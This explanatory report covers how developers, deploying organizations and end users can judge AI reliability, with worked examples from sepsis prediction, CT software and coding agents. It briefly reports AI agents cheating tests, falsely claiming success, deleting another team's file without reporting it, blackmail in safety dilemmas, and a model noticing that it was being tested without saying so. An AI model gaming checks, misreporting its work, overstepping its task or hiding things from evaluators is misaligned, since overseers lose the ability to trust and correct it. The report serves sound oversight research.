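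Developers also have to think of a group before they can examine it. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that understanding a model was usually a joint effort. They distinguish a model's *builders* from *breakers*, who look for ways it fails, and *consumers*, who use its results. In much of the work, people in different roles compared their ideas of how the model behaved, which built trust between colleagues as well as in the model. A radiologist on the CT company's staff might ask about surgical clips, which an engineer may never have seen on a scan. However, the account comes almost entirely from builders. Seventeen of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the researchers recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals.

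Developers can also anticipate failures by asking what has changed since they last had good results. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail problem mostly to such a change. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of conversations, which had been enough while people mainly used the models to chat. Then the models began to act on their own with software tools, and the training contained almost no examples of this. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, behavior in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

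### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* tools are meant to show how a model arrives at its outputs, for example by charting how much each input contributed to a prediction. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether such charts help data scientists find mistakes. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six of these problems into an exercise with a model that used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one problem, they imitated carelessly filled-in missing values by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

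Eleven data scientists examined the model with one of two popular tools. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of suspicion. The participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant saw that being 38 had the largest effect on income, admitted to not knowing why, and decided that it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Another was satisfied when a separate statistical test agreed with the chart, but the test used the same altered data, so it would have agreed either way.

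Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and showed about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared most important. Those who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model but considered it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all participants rated it favorably. None of them had built the model or faced a deadline, so commitment can't explain their leniency. But they also had little at stake, and engineers who had to answer for the model might have looked more carefully.

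Some newer tools describe a model's internal state in words, so their output is easier to read and perhaps easier to believe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One turns the internal state, a long list of numbers, into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the state, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true when a person reads them. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested without saying so. They confirmed these findings with independent methods, which is a sensible precaution with any tool that produces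 fluent explanations.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team once focused on understanding models completely but now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has made a similar move toward practical problems and measurable results. This should make it easier for developers to doubt these tools in a useful way, because they can check whether a tool meant to find a particular fault finds it.

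### What the model says about itself

Developers can usually read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or ask it to explain an answer afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such explanations are highly plausible but may not reflect what produced the answer. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without special access to its own workings. The paper cites studies in which people found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

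A developer can test a model's explanation by removing the part of the input it cites. If the explanation for classifying a review as negative is the word "terrible", but the model gives the same answer without that word, the explanation is suspect. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a changed answer proves little, because even a missing comma can change a model's output.

Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have good reason to worry if a model writes that it plans to cheat, but they learn much less if it writes nothing suspicious.

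### When AI does much of the building

So far we have assumed that developers know their systems first-hand because they built them. This is less and less true at Anthropic, where Claude writes 90% of the code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, by Anthropic's own measure.

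Developers who delegate this much still know what they asked for, which tests they chose and whatever code and results they have read. They may not know about the many small decisions the agent made. An engineer who fills in missing ages with the average, 38, will probably remember doing it when predictions spike at that age, but if an agent did it, perhaps nobody will remember. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI doing research that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

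They also argue that training an AI on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are worst at noticing. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers notice them, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. Only 17 errors now get past the reviewers instead of 26, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 74% to 35%. If they still believe it is 74%, they will catch 9 errors and conclude that about 3 remain.

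Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often this happens, though they cite some worrying behavior. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Rates on ordinary tasks could be very different, but an agent's statement that its code works is no substitute for running the code.

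AI agents do research much better when success is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failings, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer audits and on larger models, so the agents had not just learned to pass the tests they could see. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

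This is compatible with Bowkis and colleagues' concern, which is about tasks with no reliable benchmark. It also suggests that if agents can find a fix faster than people, developers should spend more of their time deciding what counts as fixed, keeping some tests away from the agents, and reading a random sample of the results themselves.

### Tools that suit developers

Someone investigating a failure needs the raw record, including the system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and any actions it took with other software. A summary is quicker to read, but its writer had to decide what was relevant, and an AI that writes one may overlook the same things as the AI that did the work.

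Developers need a good way to search long records. Keyword search works only if they know which words a failure will involve, and a trained classifier needs labeled examples, which nobody has for a new kind of failure. Shone and Dunlap tested an alternative that selects individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, by what makes them respond. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers. They may be most useful before anyone has collected examples.

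Developers also need to compare versions case by case. Two versions of the CT software could each miss 45 of the same 1,100 bleeds but have only 20 misses in common. The miss rate would be unchanged, but the new version would miss 25 bleeds that the old one caught, and radiologists who had learned the old version's weaknesses would be looking in the wrong places. Shone and Dunlap made a similar comparison inside models by matching each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

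The design of a tool can affect how critical its users are. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one group saw charts of a model that adds up the separate effects of its inputs. The other group saw charts that divided a more complex model's predictions into contributions from each input. The group with the simpler model read the charts more accurately and became more doubtful of the model than the other group did when the charts were scrambled.

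A company can test whether its tools help by planting known faults, as Kaur and colleagues did, and counting how many its engineers find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method similarly, on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and AI agents using the method investigated the model more successfully than agents using other methods. If a team finds only two of six planted faults, its failure to find any in the real system is weak evidence that there are none.

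## What should an organization check before deploying an AI system?

A hospital considering the head CT software depends on the developer for most of its evidence. But it knows far more than the developer about which scanners it owns, how many of its patients have had recent brain surgery, how busy its radiologists are at night and how much harm a missed bleed would do. The hospital therefore has to judge how far the developer's results apply to its own patients and staff, and run its own test where it can't tell.

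### Why a vendor's results may not transfer

A well-documented example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers later tested it at several health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that their results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 on AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scoring would get 0.5, so in the worst case the tool did no better than chance.

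One possible reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some of the tool's apparent accuracy may have come from the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, but its results still varied a lot.

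| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, a fair summary of the tool but a poor guide to how well it would work at any one hospital. The hospitals' cutoffs differ even more than their AUROCs. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's cutoff of 37, and Michigan's cutoff of 14 would have given Emory's staff many more alerts. The mix of patients matters too. The tool distinguished patients with and without sepsis best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

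A deployer should also ask which cases a figure leaves out. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A cutoff that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all of them. (The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because doctors may not need software to notice a patient who arrives that ill.)

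The tool's measured performance also depends on whether patients or individual scores are counted. The table gives the tool credit if a patient's score passed the cutoff at any time before sepsis began, possibly days earlier. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of a high score, it did for only 2% to 4% of high scores. Both figures are valid, but a nurse who has to respond to alerts would want to know the second one.

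Finally, a correct prediction may come too late to help. The tool's correct predictions typically came 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis at Michigan, but only 1.4 hours before it at Emory. An alert that nobody reads for an hour would be of little use at Emory. The study measured the tool's predictions, so a hospital can't learn from it whether the alerts lead to better treatment.

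Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test at least some of their models themselves. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a survey of hospitals that use predictive AI with their patient records. In 2024, 82% had tested the accuracy of at least some of their models on their own data. The share that had tested most or all of them rose from 63% in 2023 to 71%. That share was 41% among independent hospitals and 76% among members of a larger hospital system. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health analyzed the 2023 data and found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models tested more than hospitals that used someone else's. The hospitals most dependent on a vendor may therefore be the least likely to check the vendor's figures.

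These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. Only about half of the invited hospitals took part, and the survey didn't cover how large or careful the tests were, so a quick check of 30 patients could count. A further 15% said they didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, even though the respondent was usually the chief information officer.

### "AI" is too broad a thing to trust

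An organization choosing a general-purpose AI model faces even larger differences between models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, looks at the factual questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November 2026 the company put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

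Rates of cheating vary just as much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each agent works through 25 scenarios, with several repetitions. In one, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often an agent cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

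GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests but the highest guessing rate of those listed above. An organization could reasonably let it edit code and still require staff to check every fact it states. A policy that sets one level of trust for all AI, or even for a single model, would be too strict for code editing or too lax for factual claims.

Neither measure gives the error rate a deployer would see in its own work. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80% of a firm's questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another knows 40% and guesses wrongly on 20% of the rest. Both give wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. But 87% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 77% of the second's, because the first knows much more, even though it guesses more often when it doesn't know. Gray Swan's scenarios may also differ from the deployer's tasks.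 The company keeps them private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for a deployer to judge how similar they are. A deployer can use published figures like these to draw up a shortlist, then test the shortlisted models on its own work.

### What a local test can show

A hospital can test the CT software by running it silently for a few weeks, without showing radiologists the results, and comparing its output with the final diagnoses. (The health systems in Wong and colleagues' study kept Epic's old model running silently after they switched to the new one.) A silent test can't influence anyone's reading, so it measures only the software. The hospital still needs a limited trial to find out what radiologists do with the flags.

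A perfect result on 300 scans doesn't rule out an error rate near 1%, because software with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.

A small test can still detect a large increase in the error rate. Suppose the vendor's figures imply an error rate of 2%, and the hospital worries that its unusual scanner could raise this to 6%. In 200 scans, it should expect about 4 errors at a 2% rate and about 12 at 6%. If the hospital fails the software for making 8 or more errors, it has about a 5% chance of wrongly failing software with a 2% error rate and about a 92% chance of catching a 6% rate.

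The hospital should interpret the result in light of what it believed beforehand. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the rate was 6%, a pass lowers that chance to about 1% and a failure raises it to about 67%. A pass mostly rules out a 6% rate, while a failure is a reason to test more scans before sending the software back.

The test also needs enough of the cases that matter. If a tenth of scans contain a bleed, 200 random scans will include only about 20 bleeds, too few to measure how often the software misses them. A hospital that is mainly worried about missed bleeds should add past scans with known bleeds and report those results separately, because the added bleeds would make the software's flags look more reliable than they will be in practice.

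Such a test can be worth the money. Suppose the hospital reads 20,000 scans a year, its radiologists catch 60% of the software's errors, and each error they miss costs $50,000 (a fictional figure, as before). If the software's error rate is 6% instead of 2%, it makes 800 more errors a year. Radiologists catch 480 of them, and the other 320 cost $16 million. With a 10% chance that the rate is that high, the expected loss is $1.6 million a year, compared with perhaps $100,000 for the test.

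The test would pay for itself in the first year even if it prevented only a tenth of the $1.6 million loss. It won't prevent all of it, because it misses the higher rate 8% of the time, and finding a problem only helps if the hospital can then fix, restrict or stop using the software.

For a small hospital, the test can cost more than the expected loss, which is $80,000 at 1,000 scans a year. This might be part of why independent hospitals test less. They could share the cost with other small hospitals that have similar scanners and patients, or ask a larger hospital for its results.

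### What to allow and how to staff it

A test supports a particular use of the software, so the hospital should approve uses one at a time. It might let the software move flagged scans up the radiologists' list but still require them to read the rest. If a tenth of 20,000 scans a year show bleeds, radiologists who skipped the unflagged scans would miss about 80 bleeds a year at the error rates from the multi-center study.

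The hospital also has to provide the staff that the approved use requires, and the same product can require far more staff time at one hospital than at another. In Wong and colleagues' data, Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 patient visits a day. With the cutoff set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's model would have flagged about 50 patients a day at Michigan, 7 of whom later developed sepsis, and about 14 at MetroHealth, 3 of whom did. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, Michigan would need more than eight hours of nursing time a day and MetroHealth a little over two. These figures count only one alert per patient, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours.

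A deployer can easily undo its own safety calculation by leaving reviewers too little time to check the system's output. Suppose the CT software errs on 2% of the hospital's 20,000 scans a year, or 400 scans, and radiologists catch 60% of these errors, so 160 get through. If managers expect the software to save time and give radiologists more scans to read, the catch rate might fall to 40%. Then 240 errors would get through, at an extra cost of $4 million, even though the software is as accurate as before. During the trial, the hospital should therefore measure how long a proper check takes and plan its staffing around that.

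### Agents that get the right answer the wrong way

So far the deployer has been able to test a system by comparing its outputs with the right answers. This comparison can be misleading for AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

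In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent all of them instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the laboratory's margin of error and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

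Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher pointed out that an agent could easily get this wrong when moving data between two programming languages, because one counts from zero and the other from one. Every label would then be off by one video frame, but the code would run without errors and the graph would still look plausible.

An organization can partly guard against such failures with more varied test cases. A second set of videos with one unrepresentative fly would probably have exposed the shortcut. But someone who knows the field still has to look at how the agent works. The lead researcher's first check was to plot the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. Checks like this take seconds, and the people who will use the agent are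 more likely to think of them than its developer is.

The researchers also disagreed about how much to tell the agent. Detailed instructions could give away so much of the method that success would show little about the agent's ability. Sparse instructions left more for the agent to work out, and it did slightly worse with them in one small experiment. The best test instructions for a deployer are the ones its staff will write in practice. A pilot run by an enthusiast who spends an hour on each prompt may not predict how well the agent will do for everyone else.

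Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can intervene in time. In their view, companies tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge and visibility users need to decide when to use them. Complete records don't solve this, because they can be too long to read quickly. In one test they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while working on which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

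They therefore advise developers to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, to explain what each setting does, and to show the details that matter for the task instead of everything. Before signing a contract, deployers should secure the right to see logs and commission an independent review, since a vendor may be less helpful after something goes wrong. They should also give the people responsible for oversight the time, training and authority to do it, and supplement individual users' checks with checks by teams and the organization.

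The division makes sense because, in a hospital for example, the vendor controls the interface and the hospital controls how much time nurses have. But the evidence for it is limited. The fieldwork shows how agents can fail without anyone noticing, but not how often they do. The researchers were also there to evaluate agents, so they probably looked harder than most users would. Passi and Singh didn't test whether organizations that follow their advice catch more errors.

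### Monitoring and suspending the system

A test before deployment covers the patients, scanners and software version at the time, and all of these can change later. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored or re-evaluated at least some of their models after deployment, but only 58% did so for most or all of them.

To monitor the CT software, the hospital should log the software version, scanner, software result and final diagnosis for each scan. If the workflow allows it, the hospital should also record the radiologist's opinion before they see the software's result, because final reports alone can't show whether the software changed anyone's mind. The hospital should log and follow up unflagged scans as well as flagged ones, since following up only the flagged scans would reveal false alarms but not missed bleeds.

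Small samples are slow to reveal a rise in the error rate. Suppose a senior radiologist rereads 50 random scans a month, at $40 each, and the hospital investigates if the software got four or more wrong. With an error rate of 2%, this will cause a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate jumps to 6%, the hospital has only a 35% chance of noticing each month, so detection takes almost three months on average. Until then, about 27 additional errors a month get past the radiologists. Rereading 200 scans a month, and investigating at eight or more errors, would usually reveal the problem in the first month. It would cost $6,000 a month more and cause a false alarm about every 20 months.

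When the vendor updates the software or the hospital installs a new scanner, the hospital should not wait for the monthly count. It can repeat the 200-scan test before relying on the results again. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, so a deployer should also check that any evidence it reads is about the version it runs.

The hospital should decide in advance what would make it suspend the software and who can do so, even at night or against the wishes of whoever bought it. Otherwise, people will be arguing about whether eight errors is a lot while the software is still running. But suspending the software also means losing its help with bleeds that radiologists miss, so if the errors all come from one scanner, it is better to suspend it only for that scanner.

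## What helps end users rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

A hospital can choose the CT software, test it and decide when to suspend it, but the radiologist reading a scan still has to decide whether to believe a particular flag. The right overall level of trust is not enough, because a user can accept the right number of outputs and still be wrong about which ones to accept.

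### How users supervise a coding agent

Programmers who work with AI agents are among the easiest users to study, because the agent's maker can log every approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code waited for the user's approval before each action, such as running a command. Users could also turn on full auto-approval and let it work, and they could interrupt it at any time. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

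Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but instead of approving each step, they watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures can't show whether users became better at spotting mistakes. If the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns, users who interrupt 9% of turns could be catching 90% of the mistakes or, if they interrupt at random, only 9%.

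New users also have less need to interrupt, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one. Experienced users may therefore not be correcting the agent more often overall. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

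Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users toward step-by-step approval whatever they think of the agent. People who reach 750 sessions also like the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff, while they went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. Stepping in less as a system improves is roughly what calibration requires. But among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Users may supervise least where mistakes are hardest to find, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds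 of steps one at a time.

Checking the result rather than each step may be a better use of users' time, even if they haven't become better at spotting mistakes. Programmers may lose little by using this new method, because they can run the finished code to see whether it works and can undo most changes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. Radiologists can't test their reading of a scan by running it, as programmers can with code, so they have less reason to adopt the method.

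### What users say, and what they misjudge

Programmers express less trust in AI than their use of it might suggest. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarizes more than 49,000 responses and reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in their output fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it and 3% trusted it highly. Yet 84% used AI tools or planned to, The Decoder reports. Experienced programmers were the most skeptical, with 20% expressing high distrust.

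These answers may not represent programmers in general. Our World in Data points out that people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey, and that people who rely on AI for answers may visit the site less. The survey's question about AI use also changed in 2026, which makes the trend harder to follow.

People can reasonably use a tool they distrust if its output is easy to check. But the most common complaint, from 66% of respondents, was that AI solutions are almost right, which makes them hard to check. Code that fails only on an empty file, for example, can pass a quick test and cause trouble months later, whereas code that crashes immediately wastes only a few seconds.

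Users can also be wrong about whether an AI helps them at all. In early 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task (Willison). Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). People who overestimate how much time a tool saves are unlikely to ask whether correcting its output takes as much time as the tool saves.

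The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less time, with a range of 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other programmers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most.

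Programmers may be better at judging which tasks AI will help with than how much it will help. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI sped up work by about 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% across all tasks. This suggests that programmers' trust has some resolution, in Lee and See's terms, even if its overall level is wrong. But the difference is small, and the data have the gaps METR describes.

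### Whether expertise protects

In the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, expertise reduced over-reliance on AI but did not eliminate it, and moderate experience helped very little. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced readers rated only 24.8% of cases correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were within three percentage points of one another. A hospital that compared its readers only on cases the AI got right would therefore barely notice how much they differed when it was wrong.

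Warning users that an AI system is unreliable doesn't necessarily help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays despite such a warning. In another study, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases, where they most needed to question it.

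The AI's unreliability in these experiments was fairly constant. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a good system breaks down. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but edited its advice to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction.

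The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by always following the AI. Later, they did worse with the AI than physicians in the study did without it. All the AI's advice in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the rate at which they caught its errors. Their average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

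Experience made no difference to the results, but this was a weak test of expertise. More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and few were cardiologists. The breakdown was also unusually fast. A real system might decline over months or fail only on some patients, which would probably be harder to notice. But physicians in a clinic could examine the patient.

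In an earlier experiment, physicians also failed to filter out inaccurate advice. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a commentary on that experiment, proposes showing users how uncertain the advice is and teaching them the system's limits beforehand. Both remedies are plausible, and researchers have tested several others.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows how likely an output is to be right, so that the user can check doubtful outputs more carefully. In the earlier example of 1,000 CT scans, the software flagged 210 and was right about 96 of them. It could, for example, label 100 of these flags "high confidence", of which 80 are right, and the other 110 "low confidence", of which 16 are right. The high-confidence flags would then be right 80% of the time and the low-confidence flags about 15% of the time, compared with about 46% for all the flags together. A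 15% chance of a bleed is still too high to ignore, but the radiologist would know to read the high-confidence scans first and to be slower to dismiss those flags.

The display does harm if the software is confidently wrong. A model can give a decisive answer about an image unlike anything in its training data, because its score reflects how strongly it leans toward that answer, not how familiar the image is. The skin-cancer system used in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two numbers. One is the model's score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The other is a reliability score, which measures how closely the model's processing of the image matches its processing of similar training images. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11, so a user who saw only the melanoma score would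 have had no reason to doubt it.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system, like the 96% in the heart-sound trial, shows users the same level of confidence for every output. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that this figure led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI when the two disagreed. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy people observe while using a system often influences them more than the accuracy they read about. But users can observe accuracy only if they find out which outputs were right, and the heart-sound trial's procedure included no such feedback.

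Users also need to know how accurate they are themselves. If the AI's advice is 80% likely to be right, a trainee who gets 70% of faint bleeds right should follow it, but a specialist who gets 95% right should usually stick with their own reading. Ventura and colleagues mention recent research that takes into account both the user's and the AI's probability of being right. A hospital could similarly show radiologists their own record on each type of scan alongside the software's.

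An agent can also express uncertainty by stopping to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Users therefore can't assume that all is well because the agent hasn't asked a question.

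### Explanations

Ventura and colleagues summarize earlier research as showing that explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions. A user who can see the reasons for an answer can notice when they are bad, but users, like developers, can also find the explanation for a wrong answer persuasive.

An explanation helps a user judge an output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose a system is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and shows a heatmap of the areas that influenced each answer. If the heatmap looks odd for 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, the chance of an error is about 36% when the heatmap looks odd and 6% when it looks sensible, compared with 10% overall. If it looks odd at the same rate for right and wrong answers, it doesn't help the user tell them apart, though the user may still find it reassuring.

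Whether a heatmap looks odd also depends on what the viewer knows. A dermatologist might notice that the highlighted area is a hair lying across the mole, but a patient may not know which area should have been highlighted. The CT software's marks avoid this problem because a radiologist can examine the marked spot without judging why the software marked it.

Showing users that an answer is wrong may work better than explaining it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot system that estimates a user's trust from their ratings and from how often they accept its answers. The system was designed to offer explanations when this estimate exceeds the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness, but it was corrections that narrowed the gap, in all six cases where the researchers observed them. This is very weak evidence, since there were only 15 sessions and the trustworthiness estimate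 depended on an observer's judgments.

### Onboarding that shows the system's limits

Another approach is to teach people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 418 members of the British public. For each of 15 predictions from the skin-cancer system, participants rated how much they trusted it and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. Those with the best estimates earned a bonus, which gave participants a reason to pay attention but no reason to report more or less trust.

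Beforehand, the researchers divided the participants into five groups. The first saw no examples of predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the prediction.

The onboarding made little difference. Using examples of confident rather than unconfident predictions had no detectable effect on trust or its calibration. The group that learned about distortions differed reliably only from the group that saw no examples, and only on some measures. On average, the type of onboarding explained about 3% of the variation in how well participants' ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. Participants also showed no improvement over the 15 cases.

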